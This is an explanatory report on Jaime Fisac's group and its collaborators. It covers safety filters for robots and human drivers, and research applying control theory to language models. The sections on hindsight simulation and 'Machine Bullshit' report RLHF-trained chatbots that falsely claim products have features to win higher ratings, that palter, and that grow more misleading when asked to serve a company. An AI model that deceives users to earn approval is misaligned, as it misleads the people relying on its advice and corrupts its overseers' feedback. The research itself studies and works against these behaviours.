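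The researchers then let the simulated person break the hypothesis by making movements to which the car assigned a probability as low as 5%. The new policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the fully cautious one still never failed. Saving time therefore adds the risk that the robot will wrongly predict what the person will do.

### Sharing control with a driver

A filter that protects a human driver raises a different problem, because it takes control away from them. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, studied this in the motor racing project with the Toyota Research Institute. A conventional filter takes over completely at the edge of the safe set, which can feel abrupt and confusing. Their "human-centered" filter corrects the driver earlier and more gently. At each moment it picks the action a that is closest to the driver's own and satisfies

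Q(s, a) ≥ γ V(s)

Here V(s) is the safety value of the current state and Q(s, a) is the value if the car takes action a. The setting γ, which is separate from the discount factor used in training, limits how quickly the car may approach danger. For example, if V is 10 m and γ is 0.9, the filter rules out any action that would bring the value below 9 m. The critic learns Q from simulated driving, so the filter needs no equations for the car's motion. Training in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa took more than three weeks.

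The team recruited 83 participants at their university and divided them into three groups with similar driving experience. In the ten-minute main session, 29 drove with the new filter, 29 with a conventional one and 25 with none. Everyone also drove unassisted for five minutes before and after this session. Participants knew only that they might receive help from an AI.

The new filter was active for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the conventional filter, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Its users felt significantly more in control than those with the conventional filter, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and the new one did not significantly reduce collisions with the other car.

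Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with driving unassisted. The evidence for this is weaker, because unassisted drivers rated their sense of control highest on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but a modest loss could easily go undetected in groups this small. The researchers also warn that people may come to rely on the filter and learn less about driving.

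An opponent determined to cause a crash can always swerve into the car beside it, so a filter that guarded against this would never allow overtaking. To avoid making the filter this restrictive, the researchers did not treat the other cars as adversaries in training, which meant giving up worst-case protection against collisions.

### Whether filters limit what a robot can learn

Filters might also stop a robot from discovering the best way to do its task, since they block some of the actions it tries. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that this does not happen with a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one.

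The proof compares a learning problem in which the robot may choose only safe actions with one in which it may propose any action but carries out whatever the filter returns. The robot can take the same actions in both problems, so the best achievable score is the same. An RL algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one, and the robot never enters the failure set while learning.

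The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, the environment's rules stay fixed, rewards are bounded and the filter is perfect. Such a filter exists in principle for any clearly specified problem, but computing it is intractable for most real machines. The comparison is with the best policy that never fails, so a policy that risks failure might still score higher. The theorem also doesn't establish how long learning will take.

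Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to circle a track or reach a goal without hitting anything. One filter let the car act only if a simulation showed that it could still come to a safe stop, and it allowed no violations in any run. The other filter relied on the critic alone and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two standard learning methods that used no filter. With either filter, the car learned the tasks at least as well as with the standard methods.

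*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extended this work to contests between robots. Fisac is not an author, but his former student Haimin Hu is, along with two researchers at Johns Hopkins, and Donggeon David Oh and Duy Phuong Nguyen from Princeton. Two Go2 robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The researchers trained one robot with a learned filter from the start. They compared it with four standard methods of safe RL, each with and without the same filter added after training, for eight baselines in all.

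The robot trained with the filter won 76.5% of its simulated matches, compared with 56.0% for the best baseline. Adding the filter to the other robots after training made them safer but not competitive. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut the strongest baseline's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Those robots had never learned to work with a filter and kept proposing actions that it rejected. The objection that filters harm performance is therefore right here, when a designer adds one after training.

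The team also ran the second game on a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. Using the new method, the robot scored in seven attacks and held out in seven defences, compared with five and six for the best of the four unfiltered baselines. Differences of one or two trials could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues proved that an opponent who also keeps to safe actions cannot exploit a robot that has learned an equilibrium strategy under perfect filters. Their learned filter was imperfect, and the robot broke a safety rule in 10% of the simulated matches between equals.

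### Checking a learned filter

The proofs behind *Deception Game*, filtered learning and the touchdown contest all assume an exact filter. On walking robots and racing cars, a neural network replaces the exact filter, so the proofs apply only as far as the network is accurate, and the evidence for its accuracy comes from trials. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (June 2026), Hu looked for a stronger form of evidence. The paper builds on *Deception Game*, but Hu wrote it alone at Johns Hopkins, not in Fisac's laboratory.

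Hu tested the learned filter on a larger version of the road crossing, with 18 state variables and a simulated person who had learned to mislead the car. The filter, which accounts for what the car will learn, kept it safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials, and the car almost always finished in time. A filter that ignored the car's beliefs kept it safe in 77.7% of trials, and the car finished in time in only 37.6%. However, the learned filter failed more often than the exact solution had in the smaller problem.

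Hu then ran 20,000 more simulations and used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failures. Based on the 438 failures, Hu certified that the filter is safe at least 97.34% of the time, with a one in 100,000 chance that this figure is too high. In 338 of those failures, the car had also misjudged the person. Hu therefore trained a second network to predict when this would happen, and certified the filter only for starting situations in which the car was likely to judge the person correctly. Failures fell to 107, and the certified safety rate rose to 99.21%.

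These percentages apply to encounters like the simulated ones, with the same simulated opponent. They also depend on the assumption that the filter does not change how the encounters unfold. Hu acknowledges that this may be false when the robot's actions strongly influence the other person, as when two drivers negotiate a merge.

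## Why did he turn to language models, and what does he propose?

Fisac argues for applying control theory to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) because a chatbot's answers, like a car's movements in traffic, affect what people do next. He writes on his laboratory page that neither robotics nor generative AI yet has strong safety assurances, but that "each may contain the key to the other".

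He made the argument in full with Andrea Bajcsy in *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024). They pointed out that ChatGPT had gained 100 million weekly users within about a year, more than the 90 million people who fly each week. Certified parts and trained pilots protect air passengers, and they asked what was protecting ChatGPT's users. Control engineers can analyse a feedback loop, in which each move changes the situation for the next. But they usually describe the world by hand, with a few numbers such as position and speed, and their models of people are crude. Language models have learned from huge amounts of text how people talk and behave in many kinds of situations. But their developers mostly train them to give better individual answers, and have no mature method for working out where a long exchange could lead.

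### A conversation as a safety game

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values from their needs, such as avoiding serious injury or financial ruin. An AI system should promote the person's values as well as it can, but it must meet their needs at all times, which is how Bajcsy and Fisac define safety.

The full state of a conversation consists of the outside world, what the person believes and intends, and the AI's internal state. For a chatbot, the internal state could be a numerical encoding of the conversation so far. The AI has direct access only to its internal state, so Bajcsy and Fisac carry out the whole analysis on that state, which they call z. It represents everything the AI knows or can infer about the user and the situation, and every message from either side changes it. The failure set contains every z in which the AI judges that the user may have come to serious harm.

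An imagined adversary plays the human, and always picks the worst response that the AI considers possible at that moment. With h for the safety margin, the safety value function is:

V(z₀) = max over π_AI of min over π_H of min over t ≥ 0 of h(z_t)

Here π_AI is the AI's strategy for choosing replies, π_H is the adversary's strategy for choosing the human's responses, and h(z_t) is the margin at step t. As with a robot, V is the smallest margin when both sides play optimally, and a negative value means the AI cannot rule out harm, whatever it says.

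In the paper's example, a child whose parents are out asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Suppose the margin is 1 if the child microwaves a china bowl and −1 if the bowl is metal. If the chatbot tells the child to microwave the kernels in a bowl, the adversary picks the metal bowl, so the smallest margin is −1. If the chatbot specifies a microwave-safe bowl and warns against metal, and its model of the child rules out the child ignoring the warning, the smallest margin is 1. The value before the chatbot replies is 1, because the better reply is still available.

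A safety filter for a chatbot works like one for a robot, except that the monitor checks replies instead of movements. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a conversation starting in a safe state will never enter the failure set if the monitor is accurate and the person's responses stay within the range the AI accounts for.

Harm is much harder to define in a conversation than in a collision. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for the definition: rules written by designers and society, common sense that the model has learned, the user's own statements (about an allergy, for example), and needs that the AI infers from the user's behaviour. To illustrate common sense, they prompted GPT-4 to look for harm in a conversation about making popcorn, and it identified the risk that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal, and acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the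 distress that a racist remark causes. Since the failure set contains only what the AI classifies as harmful, the proof does not cover harm that the AI fails to recognise.

The range of human responses is just as hard to set. If designers include everything a person might do, almost any advice could lead to disaster. They could instead exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful, which seems reasonable for an adult making popcorn. But the paper also cites a chatbot that encouraged a person's thoughts of self-harm, and excluding deliberate self-harm would leave out that danger. Bajcsy and Fisac propose using language models to generate plausible human responses, and they describe the right degree of pessimism as an open problem. They expect that learned systems will support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare disasters.

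They also warn that someone could use the same analysis to build an AI that manipulates its users. They reply that a safety filter considers all plausible responses without estimating which are likely, so its predictions are harder to exploit. This is a fair defence of the filter, but it does not cover a system trained with the same tools for another purpose.

### Judging advice by its consequences

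Kaiqu Liang, one of Fisac's doctoral students, studied a narrower problem in how developers train chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters usually score a conversation when it ends, before anyone has acted on the advice, so they have to guess how the advice will turn out. The chatbot's answer influences that guess, so a model can earn a higher score by making raters too optimistic.

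In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu, Fisac, Tom Griffiths and colleagues (2025) proposed delaying the rating until the rater has seen what the advice might lead to. They call this hindsight simulation. After the chatbot answers, a simulated user decides what to do, and a language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome. The rater sees this outcome before scoring the conversation.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small Meta models from 2023 and 2024, to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer could see at most their prices. Buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B,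 simulated both the customers and the raters, so the training used no human feedback.

With ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true scores fell below zero. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The RLHF model claimed that two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

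The team then recruited 200 people to shop using a Llama-3-8B chatbot, half with each version. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
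| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. But participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had assigned, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. The study is good evidence about this shopping task but weaker evidence about advice on health or money, where consequences take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

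The simulated consequences may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because the world model predicts the result of a given choice without using the chatbot's answer, so nothing the chatbot says can change the prediction. But if the world model underestimates the risk of an investment, training will still favour advice to buy it. The shopping task hardly tested this problem, because the outcome depended on a table of product features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

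The effect carried over to some other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 for avoiding false statements before training. After training on the shopping task, it averaged 0.50 with hindsight and 0.43 with ordinary RLHF. The Safe Robotics Laboratory announced in April 2026 that the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted the paper for its 2026 conference.

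### Indifference to truth

Training may have confused the model about the products, leading to the false claim about 8K resolution, or the model may still have had the right information but stopped reporting it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Machine Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it.

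Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it, y is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. If a model is just as likely to say that a phone supports 5G when p is low as when p is high, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index is close to 0 both for an honest model, whose r is near 1, and for a consistent liar, whose r is near −1.

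The researchers reused the shopping models from the hindsight work and built 3,600 scenarios in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or was listed without information about it. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases where it was absent and 20.9% of cases where the information was missing. After RLHF, those figures were 67.9% and 84.5%, and the index rose by 0.285. The models' multiple-choice answers deteriorated less, and Liang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had confused the model about what was true.

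They also looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are literally true. For example, an investment adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but leaving out its high risks. All four became more common after RLHF. Paltering also became more harmful, as the associated loss in the customer's score grew from 0.49 to 0.89.

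These results show what can happen when developers train a model only for immediate satisfaction, but not how much ordinary commercial training contributes to misleading language, because the raters were simulated and the task gave the chatbot information that the customer lacked. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same training increased each kind of misleading language by only 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shopping task.

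The team also tested commercial models without retraining them, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024. Asking the models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering. Asking them to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased all four kinds, and unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures may not apply to assistants in late 2026.

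People disagree about what counts as bullshit. In studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, agreement between raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, and it matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time. When at least 80% of the people agreed, it always matched them. It is therefore a reasonable judge of clear cases, but the counts of paltering and empty rhetoric also include many unclear ones. The figures on false product claims are more reliable because the researchers could check each claim against the information available to the chatbot.

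Some critics object that a language model has no beliefs or intentions, and so cannot bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature website, makes this objection to an earlier paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. Liang and colleagues answer a similar argument by treating the outcomes a model favours as its "effective" intent and its internal picture of the world as its "effective" belief. Their index requires only the effective belief, although a multiple-choice answer measures it only indirectly.

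*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a paper from outside the group, agrees that RLHF leads models to make things up confidently, but calls the result "structural indifference" rather than deception. The disagreement is partly about words, since *Machine Bullshit* uses "deception" for any positive claim that the chatbot's information does not support. Both papers blame training that rewards how an answer comes across. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues recommend hindsight simulation as a remedy.

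### Recovering instead of refusing

Hindsight simulation changes how developers train a model. The safety filter that Bajcsy and Fisac had proposed would work on a model that has already been trained, and their two groups built a version of it in 2025. Most existing guardrails for language models block requests or answers that they classify as unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that blocking can itself be dangerous. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to give the next command will not prevent the crash.

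Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024. The researchers trained it with the discounted safety rule from Fisac's 2019 work, using text descriptions of the situation in place of positions and speeds. Like a robot's safety filter, it overrides only actions it predicts will lead to failure. It can protect different language models without retraining because it uses only their outputs.

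In a simulated driving task, ReGuard read a description of the road and chose at each step whether to steer left, right or straight. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove by itself, compared with 39.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting and 31.7% for GPT-4o. Neither OpenAI model was trained on the task, so the gap reflects ReGuard's training more than a difference in general ability. A more informative benchmark is a controller that received exact positions instead of text. It succeeded in 85.2% of runs, so working from text lowered ReGuard's success rate by about eight percentage points.

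The team also compared ReGuard with a conventional guardrail, a classifier modelled on Meta's LlamaGuard, in protecting three other Llama models. The classifier had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it detected danger, and it did not help the models reach the goal more often. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier looked just one step ahead and often detected danger too late to prevent a crash. ReGuard jointly learned when to intervene and how to recover, and all three models succeeded most often with it.

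ReGuard still identified only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates its ability to recover.

The shopping test was much smaller. A chatbot had to bring the total of an online cart below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, while the model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

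In a third test, the language model gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B. ReGuard's interventions raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to emphasise the danger to this driver and write the safe action in capitals. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

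These experiments avoided the hardest parts of the 2024 proposal. Distance to an obstacle and money left in a budget are easier to measure than psychological harm. The training also left out the imagined adversary, and the driver receiving advice was a fixed simulation, so the method does not protect against a person's worst possible response. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, which many uses of AI lack, and that each guardrail handles only one fixed definition of safety.

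### Work on AI safety beyond the laboratory

Pandya and colleagues presented the guardrail work at IASEAI'26, where Fisac was programme co-chair. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of which Fisac is an inaugural member, organised the conference. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes the association as an independent nonprofit that connects researchers, policy groups, civil society and industry. IASEAI'26 was its second annual conference and, according to Fisac's biography, the first with peer review. Maastricht University's *Second annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a record of one person's attendance, gives the dates as 24 and 25 February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries met at UNESCO House in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI,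 Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

Public statements by Fisac on particular AI laws or the likelihood of an AI catastrophe are hard to find. His clearest comments on policy are in his 2024 paper with Bajcsy, where they warn that future systems able to plan far ahead could serve someone else's agenda at their users' expense. They still call themselves "cautiously optimistic", provided that developers build in safety mechanisms that unauthorised people cannot remove or alter. They write that this will require standards and regulatory oversight, but that researchers must first establish which assurances are possible.
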